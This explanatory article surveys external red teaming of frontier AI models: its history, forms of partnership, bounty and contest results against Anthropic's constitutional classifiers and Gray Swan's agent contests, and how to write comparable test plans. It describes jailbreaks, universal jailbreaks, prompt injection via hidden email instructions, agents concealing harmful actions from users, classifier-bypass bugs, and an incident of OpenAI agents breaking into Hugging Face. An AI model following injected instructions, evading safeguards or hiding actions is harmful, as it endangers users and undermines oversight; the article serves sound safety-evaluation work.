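# External red teaming of frontier AI: how independent researchers, academic groups and company security teams work together

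## What external red teaming is and who takes part

In external red teaming, people outside an AI company deliberately try to make its model or the protections around it fail, so that the failures can be measured and fixed. The companies are the frontier labs, the few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The outsiders include government institutes, specialist non-profits, university groups and people working alone. Some test a model before its release, under contract and with special access. Others test it after release through ordinary accounts.

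*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", a definition taken from a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), what counts as AI red teaming remains unclear because the organisations and working practices around it are still forming.

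### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). The American think tank RAND later ran Cold War simulations with the Soviet Union as the red side. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using red teams to attack classified systems and find weaknesses before real intruders did.

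Computer security also uses penetration tests, in which experts look for holes in a system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes red teaming from these tests because a red team first models an attacker and then maps the weaknesses that attacker could use. The distinction matters for AI too, because a chatbot that withstands an amateur for an afternoon may not withstand a paid expert for a month. If a test doesn't define the attacker, its results are hard to interpret.

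*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was early in proposing red teaming for AI, but it left open what skills an attacker would need. Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues think part of the original practice has been lost, because military red teams questioned the plan itself, while AI testers mostly look for flaws in an existing model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues from a security perspective that testers should also attack the ordinary software in an AI system. This matters more now that chatbots do more than produce text.

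### What testers attack, and how they count

Testers can test the model itself, its safeguards, or an agent. They test the model to learn what it is able to do at all. The safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitors and account controls that should stop harmful use. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, that acts over many steps instead of only answering.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse help with breaking into other people's computers, then gives an outside team a list of twenty forbidden requests. The chatbot refuses all twenty when asked plainly, but one tester finds a way of presenting a request that gets a usable answer. This is a jailbreak, an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. If the same method works on most of the other nineteen requests, the team has found a universal jailbreak, a single attack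 pattern that works across many different harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is much worse because anyone who learns it can reuse it with little further effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found one in GPT-5.5, which drew out forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

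If the company then gives its chatbot access to users' email, a stranger could send a user a message with a hidden line telling the chatbot to forward the user's private files. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. It can happen without the user asking for anything harmful or the attacker having an account. A model that withstands every jailbreak on the team's list could still follow the hidden instructions.

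Testing a chatbot with its safeguards on is a poor way to find out how much harm would follow if they failed, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. So the company may lend the team a helpful-only model, which it has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Before release, the team will probably also be working on a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training. Customers often get a different version, so a finding about the March checkpoint may not hold for the April release.

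Test results also depend on the harness and the budget. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and control logic during a test. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the strongest behaviour the system can show within a stated budget. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, cited by OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The institute would have underestimated the model if it had stopped at 10 million. A finding that a model could not do a task therefore applies only to the harness and budget used in the test.

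A grader, which may be a person or a program, then determines which attacks worked. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested an Anthropic model together, US AISI used an automated grader for the attacks on the model's safeguards.

An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is close to meaningless without definitions of an attempt and a success, because the same chatbot can produce very different figures. If the team tries each of the twenty requests ten times and the grader counts 30 of the 200 attempts as successes, the rate is 15%. But if those 30 successes fall on twelve different requests, the safeguards failed at least once on 60% of the list. A stricter grader, who rejects answers too vague to help someone break into computers, might discard half of the 30 successes and lower the rate to 7.5%.

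### Red teaming, evaluation, probing and audit

People call nearly any outside test "red teaming", and OpenAI has changed how it uses the term. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's third-party assessments into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing. It treats red teaming as a separate activity that stress-tests specific safeguards and supplies data for new evaluations.

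In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to measure a capability or risk, such as how well a model can hack. In a methodology review, the company runs the experiment and outsiders check the reasoning. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may download and retrain. OpenAI retrained the model for the worst misuse it could devise, an experiment that few organisations outside the large labs have the infrastructure to repeat. In expert probing, specialists test the model with tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts used a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, so they had no refusals to get around. They took it through their own biological scenarios and scored how much it would help a novice.

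A year earlier, though, Ahmad and colleagues had counted very similar work as red teaming, in which scientists tried out OpenAI's o1 models on protocols for biological experiments. Readers who see the term in a system card, the document of test results that a lab issues with a new model, will learn more from what the testers did than from the label. One exercise can also include both kinds of work. The joint American and British test of 2024 measured biological, cyber and software-development capabilities, and assessed the effectiveness of the safeguards separately.

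An audit is a larger undertaking that checks a company's claims against many kinds of evidence, including internal documents and processes as well as test scores. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, set out four levels of assurance for audits and argued that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Jailbreaking, by contrast, can be done with just a user account. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the early tests that METR, a well-known independent evaluator, ran with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, without the formal arrangements and access commitments that METR thought third-party evaluators should have.

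### The parties and what they want

Within the company, safety staff want to learn about failures early enough to fix them. They usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results. Security staff worry that testers might take sensitive material or leak it by accident. The company also wants to protect its trade secrets and release its product.

METR began with one person, Beth Barnes. According to TIME, she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside body should be developing tests for dangerous abilities. Her project started as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became METR in December 2023. It first looked for signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own, and later for autonomous action more broadly. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though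 companies give it access and tokens. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or covertly work against their developers. SecureBio tests biological capabilities, including knowledge of virology. Each group wants early access to the strongest models because what it studies hardly exists in weaker ones.

Governments have their own testers. The two institutes that ran the 2024 test are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test models to protect national security and the public, under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary.

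University groups study how well models resist attack or what new abilities they have, and a result they cannot publish is of little use to them. Individual researchers have the most varied backgrounds. Some are skilled jailbreakers, while others are doctors, lawyers or people who know the politics of a region where nobody at the lab has lived. Many join through contests and bounties. Some test models without being invited, and they have reason to want a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans.

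### Why invite an attack, and why believe the result

The most obvious reason to use outside testers is that they find problems. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found that they could get sexual content past the filters by asking for innocent objects that resemble it, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech mode found cases where the model imitated the user's voice, which nobody had intended. Ahmad and colleagues give both examples, and add that human testers are most useful when a system is so new that it has no reliable benchmark.

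Companies also use red teaming to reassure themselves and others. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that firms advertise such tests when they launch products, and that this reassures the public, governments and investors. That motive conflicts with the search for flaws, because an easy test reassures people as well as a hard one until something goes wrong.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a better argument. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. The public then relies on people who have seen the material and hold no shares in the company.

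External red teaming only works if outsiders are free to report unfavorable findings, and there is some evidence that they are. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research. It stated publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a criticism companies rarely make of their own work. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on.

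Still, independence comes in degrees. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says the labs "have all the bargaining power". METR itself has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing. The labs choose their reviewers, and under the terms that OpenAI described in 2025, it also reviewed and approved what assessors published, for confidentiality and accuracy. An outsider's reassuring result deserves more trust than the company's own roughly to the extent that the outsider could have published a worrying one. Independence also doesn't fix a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to get results that apply much beyond the settings the testers tried.

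### From GPT-4 to the embedded assessors

OpenAI has used external red teams since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and with GPT-4 it began giving outside organisations early checkpoints to evaluate. The Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous autonomy, warned that a reliable judgment would require the final version of the model and the chance to do its own fine-tuning (further training). Government institutes also began testing models, and published their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. By July 2025, OpenAI had named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). External testers then began to examine the companies' own precautions as well as their models. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, and in March 2026 it published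 a red-teaming exercise against the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and pressure for closer inspection rose sharply. In September leading labs signed a White House accord that promised independent outside assessment. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access close to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI kept control over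 much of what the assessors could see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

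## Choosing the form of partnership

Older and cheaper arrangements exist alongside the embedded assessors of autumn 2026. A lab can recruit a panel of experts, hire a specialist evaluator, sign an agreement with a government institute, give university researchers access, or pay anyone who manages to break the model. These arrangements produce different kinds of evidence, so a lab should decide what it wants to learn before choosing one.

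The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives three reasons for bringing in outsiders. They can confirm the lab's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test how robust a safety claim is by using their own methods, including attacks. They can also supply skills and staff that the lab lacks. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may need independent testing as well. Following this advice requires the lab to know how close its model is to a threshold, and outsiders might find that the lab's estimate is wrong.

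### The forms compared

An expert panel suits a new kind of system, when nobody yet knows what to look for. A specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research suits a narrow, hard question that needs its own tools. However, the Forum warns that few such organisations exist and that their methods vary in quality.

Government institutes are most useful where the lab lacks the data or expertise to judge a danger, especially in classified areas. University groups are a good choice for finding new classes of attack and explaining why they work. Bounties and contests bring in many determined people at once, so they give some idea of how long a safeguard can withstand attack.

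The figures in the table come from particular exercises held between 2024 and 2026. The other entries are rough judgments, and individual agreements differ.

| Form | Question it answers best | Number of attackers | Secrecy needed | Time | Cost to the lab | What can be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited expert panel | What could go wrong that nobody has listed? | Dozens to more than 100 | High, because testers see unreleased versions | About four months for GPT-4o | High: pay, support and staff time | The lab's summary, with selected examples |
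| Contracted specialist evaluator | Does a safety claim survive someone else's methods? | A small team | High, especially if the safeguards are off | Weeks, often set by the release date | Engineering time, computing and sometimes a fee | The evaluator's report, usually after a confidentiality check |
| Government institute | Does the model add to national-security risks? | A small team | Very high, on both sides | Weeks, often repeated for later models | Mostly staff time | A summary or joint report without sensitive detail |
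| Academic access programme | Is there a new class of attack, and why does it work? | One research group at a time | Low, because the model is already on sale | Months | Low: free credits | A full paper, once the lab has had time to fix the flaw |
| Invited bounty | How much effort does it take to break this safeguard? | 183 active testers in Anthropic's | Medium | Two months | $95,000 in payments, plus staff time | Totals and outcomes, with most attacks withheld |
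| Open contest | How do these models fare against a crowd? | 339 to nearly 2,000 | Low for the model, high for the attacks that work | One week to a month | $40,000 to $171,800 in prizes | Counts and success rates, with most attacks withheld |

Some open exercises aim for breadth more than skill. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in autumn 2024. Any US resident could apply to try to break three language models. A challenge in Singapore tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Professional jailbreakers would be a poor choice for that work because it requires people who can recognize when an answer is insulting in Tamil or Thai.

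### How OpenAI builds a red team

Ahmad and colleagues describe the steps OpenAI follows, most of which would also suit another lab. The first is choosing testers. Staff write down what they don't know about the model and who might misuse it, then recruit accordingly. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned about misinformation and bias, so they needed different testers. They also consider testers' languages, professions, ages, genders and locations.

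The next decision is which version of the model to give testers. An early snapshot without safeguards shows roughly what the model can do while there is still time to change its training, but it is awkward to use and may be weaker than the finished model. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the refusals and filters, though perhaps not the monitoring and account bans that will back them up. The released product has all of these safeguards, but it is already available to the public when testing begins.

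The interface affects what testers try. With a programming interface (API), they can send large numbers of prompts by script. Testing in the consumer app comes closest to how ordinary users will use the model. OpenAI has also used a purpose-built platform that shows several answers to a prompt side by side. Testers explore more freely in a chat window than in a data-labelling form, which directs them to set tasks.

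OpenAI then writes instructions for testers that describe the model and its existing safeguards, list the priority risks, and explain how to use the interface and record findings. The instructions leave testers free to explore when the aim is to discover new risks, but can specify the attacker to imitate and the format of the results when the risk is already known.

Record-keeping is probably the step most worth getting right. Testers save the exact prompt and output, label the type of harm, rate its severity and explain how they chose the rating. The explanation matters because one tester may rate as "high" what another rates as "medium", and the engineer who reads the entry weeks later can't ask everyone what they meant.

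After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' originals, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. A lab can rerun such a test cheaply on later models, which helps justify the cost of the panel.

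External red teaming has drawbacks besides its financial cost. Testers have to think like abusers and read the model's responses, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also warn that many testers have research or business interests of their own, and that early access gives them a head start over rivals who weren't invited.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes such a campaign for a model that could listen and speak. More than 100 testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, took part from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested early checkpoints that handled only audio and text, one exchange at a time. In the second, 30 people tested versions with image input and the first safeguards, in both short and longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested later versions with better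 safeguards. In the last, 65 people talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app.

This campaign uncovered the voice-imitation flaw, which was rare and which nobody would have thought to put on a list of forbidden requests. In one recording, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI responded by training the model on a few preset voices and adding a classifier, a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, but that the system may refuse too often when the conversation isn't in English. The panel discovered the problem, but panels of this kind aren't designed to measure how often a problem occurs or how well a fix works.

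### One defence against several sets of attackers

Anthropic has tested successive versions of one defence through a bounty, a public challenge and private expert testing, so the results can be compared to see how much the form of partnership affects them. The defence, called constitutional classifiers, uses separate models to screen what users send to the chatbot and what it sends back. Anthropic trains these models on artificial examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

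*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an invited bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who report security flaws. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 became active. They worked from ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours on the work (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

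None of the 113 reports that testers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A defence that refuses that many requests is far easier to make robust, but no company could sell it.

The testers also exploited the scoring, which was the weakest part of the exercise. Many of the best reports reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, though it would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

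The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's web post on the same research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days, but then four entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

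The crowd succeeded where the invited testers had failed, but the two exercises differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of opening the test to the public. The crowd probably spent fewer hours, and the public challenge seems to have used a later version of the defence, which Anthropic had adjusted to refuse far fewer harmless requests. Participants could also check their answers with an automated grader as they went, while most bounty testers got one retry after feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader, and that in normal service the company could have patched the classifiers during the week. The results do show that when a defence holds against one group under one set of rules, that is weak evidence that it will hold against another group under different rules.

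*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later bounties for attacks on the defence, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older design. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Against a redesigned classifier, which reads each answer together with the question, testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One of them worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

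Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the next version, which is cheaper to run and screens traffic in two stages, but no universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A lab that had run only the bounty would have believed that no universal jailbreak existed. Most likely, the best attackers did not take part in the bounty, or the rewards did not justify so much work.

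Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, while the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this their strongest result, and the low refusal rate certainly makes it more useful than the prototype's. The improvement in robustness over the older design is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if the discoveries are independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

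Anthropic had also changed the rules along the way, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and moving reward money from narrow attacks to universal ones. These changes were sensible for a company that wants better reports, but they make it harder to compare scores across versions. A lab that plans to track progress over several bounties should keep at least some of the questions fixed.

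### Contests for AI agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a website where anyone can attack AI models for prizes. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025 it held a contest to attack AI agents, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, some of them unreleased, for prizes worth $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest had 44 simulated settings, in areas such as finance and healthcare, and attackers broke every model in all of them.

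Prompt injection had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for talking to the agent directly. The average for both together was 12.7%. The contest calculated these rates per session. The success rate per attempt was only about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

Gray Swan's next contest, at the end of 2025, dealt only with prompt injection and set a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

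These figures do not estimate how often criminals would succeed, because the attackers could see the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Outsiders rarely have these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Effort was also uneven, since participants chose which models to attack and a few skilled people produced a large part of the successes. However, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is therefore probably real, but ranking models that are a few tenths of a percentage point apart would be unwise.

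The earlier contest had a related timing problem. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after attackers had already worked out methods on other models. Because attacks carry over from one model to another, this may have inflated o3's failure rate.

Contests also produce a collection of working attacks. Gray Swan picked 4,700 from the first contest and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 tries. After the second contest, each partner lab received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. The British and American institutes received all the attacks, which gives them a view across competing companies that no single lab has. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, none of which had worked on any closed model.

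Contest results go out of date as soon as labs release new models, so Gray Swan now holds the contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also announces a three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection and other labs, on agents in the harnesses that customers use. The bounty should remove one weakness of the earlier contests, in which attackers faced simulated tools and prepared conversations.

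### What university groups gain and lack

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give researchers free credits for their models. This removes much of the cost to a university group of sending many thousands of prompts. The group also chooses its own question and can publish its method in enough detail for others to check, which a contracted evaluator often can't do.

However, the group usually gets the same product that everyone else can buy. Credits don't give it access to an unreleased checkpoint or a helpful-only model, and Dziemian and colleagues note that frontier companies don't normally show users the raw reasoning traces. When an attack fails, the researchers may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attempt. The company may also update the model halfway through the study. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access could help with thorough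 elicitation and with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the kinds of access they set out for red teamers don't include it.

Academic groups can partly get around this. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of aggregate data on how people use Claude. Academics can also join a bounty, as some did with Anthropic's, or run their own attacks with the software from Gray Swan's second contest. Even so, a group that depends on credits will mostly find problems after release. That is acceptable if the group finds a new class of attack that will matter for years, but much less so if it finds a flaw that should have delayed the launch.

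Credits also cause problems for labs, because people use them for purposes other than red teaming. In its later bounties, Anthropic stopped giving out credits and instead gave testers a special model name that was free to use. When it counted queries, it also excluded users whom the classifiers had rarely blocked, because they might not have been red teaming.

### When the red team belongs to an investor

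OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included results from Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft's testers are skilled and don't work for OpenAI, but Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds its models into its own products. If GPT-5 had launched late or with a reputation for being unsafe, Microsoft would have lost money too.

Microsoft's testing is still useful, because a company about to offer a model to its own customers has a strong reason to find the flaws first, and may look harder than a neutral evaluator with two weeks and a small budget. The conflict of interest arises at publication, since Microsoft benefits from learning about a serious flaw privately but loses if the public hears of it. The Frontier Model Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of an effective assessment, and an investor can't easily offer that. In the Forum's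 terms, Microsoft supplied extra expertise. Any flaw its team reports deserves to be taken seriously, since the company had no reason to invent it, but its reassurance that a model is safe should count for only a little more than OpenAI's own.

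## Writing a test plan whose results can be compared

Suppose a lab's own team attacks a chatbot 300 times and never gets past its safeguards, while an outside team succeeds 12 times in 200 attempts. Nobody can tell from these totals whether the outside team found a weakness that the lab missed, because the teams may have attacked different versions of the chatbot, asked it for different things or counted success differently. Writing these choices down before the test is better, because neither team yet knows which ones would make its results look good.

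A plan for an imaginary test of this kind might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The safeguards stop a skilled amateur from getting usable help with breaking into computers |
| Attacker | One person who can program, with a paid account, $1,000 and no inside information |
| System | The release candidate of 3 March, with web search and all filters on, and account bans off |
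| Requests | 20 harmful requests that testers see, 20 more that they don't, and 200 harmless ones |
| Success | An answer with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gives |
| Grader | A program grades every attempt, then two people read all the attempts it flags and a random sample of the rest |
| Budget | Ten testers with 20 hours each |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when the hours run out, however many attacks have worked |

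### What the test should show

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs its own test set-up: that a model can do something, that a set of safeguards can withstand attack, and that one system does better than another under equal conditions.

To measure what a model can do, testers should give it the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising break-ins) when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information as a session grows longer. A team that left out compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI wants teams measuring capability to report their harness and tools, the tokens, money and time they used, and why they think the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use.

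To test a claim about safeguards, testers need to use the strongest attack that the assumed attacker could credibly mount, including any software the attacker would write for it. The testers who found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 wrote such software. OpenAI points out that testing with simple prompts shows only that the safeguards resist simple prompts, while an unrealistically large budget can make a successful attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

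To compare systems, testers have to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for each one, and use either the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, works this way. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models instead of putting new scores next to old ones. It left out 19 others, some because they were no longer available, which tends to happen to early entries in long-running comparisons.

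A team that wants to support both a capability claim and a comparison will probably need two set-ups. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used both. When it estimates time horizons, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness, although it knows this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. The low limit makes sense for comparing models, but it would be a mistake to use the results to judge how dangerous a model is.

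OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. The baseline is reasonable because many users will run the models that way. But OpenAI's models may be better suited to Codex than competitors' models are, so it would be safer to use several harnesses when comparing models from different companies.

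A test can also compare safeguards. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model, based on more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

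These figures are FAR.AI's own, but a gap this large is unlikely to result from scoring alone. They do not show that the two stronger models are secure, because FAR.AI used known techniques and did not test what a skilled attacker with a new idea could do. FAR.AI also describes the matching safety standard as a minimum.

### The attacker and the system

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and writes a justification. AISI would like outsiders to review this justification and the public to see it, with redactions where necessary. Outside teams can either gather the evidence themselves or assess what the developer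 has gathered. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers.

The first step is the most useful one for a test plan. In AISI's example, a company's policy forbids users to carry out cyber attacks with its model, and AISI turns this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. A single successful attack counts against the requirement, whereas no test could refute the policy, which is only a rule for users.

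AISI also wants the developer to name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. In practice, the plan should give the attacker's skill, time and money, the kind of account they hold, and what they know about the defences. An outside team with inside knowledge can still imitate a less informed attacker, but only if the plan specifies this.

The entry for the system should be precise enough for another team to rebuild the set-up. OpenAI's list includes the model, its reasoning setting (how much it reasons before answering), its tools, the harness and the safeguards. The safeguards need the most careful description because a test rarely covers all of them. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, from access safeguards, which keep attackers off the service. If a lab exempts testers from account bans so they can keep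 working, the test covers the filters but not the bans.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a way to deal with this. The developer tests its safeguards separately, estimates how much effort each one adds for an attacker, and combines the estimates. If a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and the company bans an account after about three hours of suspicious use, the attacker needs roughly ten accounts, and the effort of getting them is part of the defence. The developer can then use this estimate to model how much such obstacles would discourage real misuse. AISI worked through the method for a hypothetical company. A real company would struggle most with modelling the effect on misuse, because nobody has good data on how many attackers would give up when a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find.

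### The requests

A test measures how a system responds to particular requests, so two teams that use different requests may get different results from the same chatbot. Their tests should have at least some requests in common, and the teams should keep the requests private where possible. OpenAI warns of contamination, in which a model does well because the tasks or answers were in its training data or because it found them online during the test. Tests of safeguards have a similar problem, since a company could train its filters on the requests that testers plan to use.

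METR guards against another kind of leak by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small set of development tasks before running the model on a larger, separate test set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If its staff tuned the harness on the test tasks, they would partly be measuring their own knowledge of the answers. A red team can likewise develop its attacks on some harmful requests and count successes on others, which also gives a fairer test of whether a jailbreak is universal.

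Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the scoring rejects correct answers, and OpenAI considers such faults common enough to count as a standard risk. A red team can find many of them by first trying its requests on a helpful-only model. If that model can't give a useful answer, a failed attack on the guarded version doesn't show that the safeguards worked. The harmless requests in the plan also matter, because without them a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

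### What counts as a success

Small differences in definition can change a result. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak when it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that works on six of eight requests would not qualify, but it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's later bounties.

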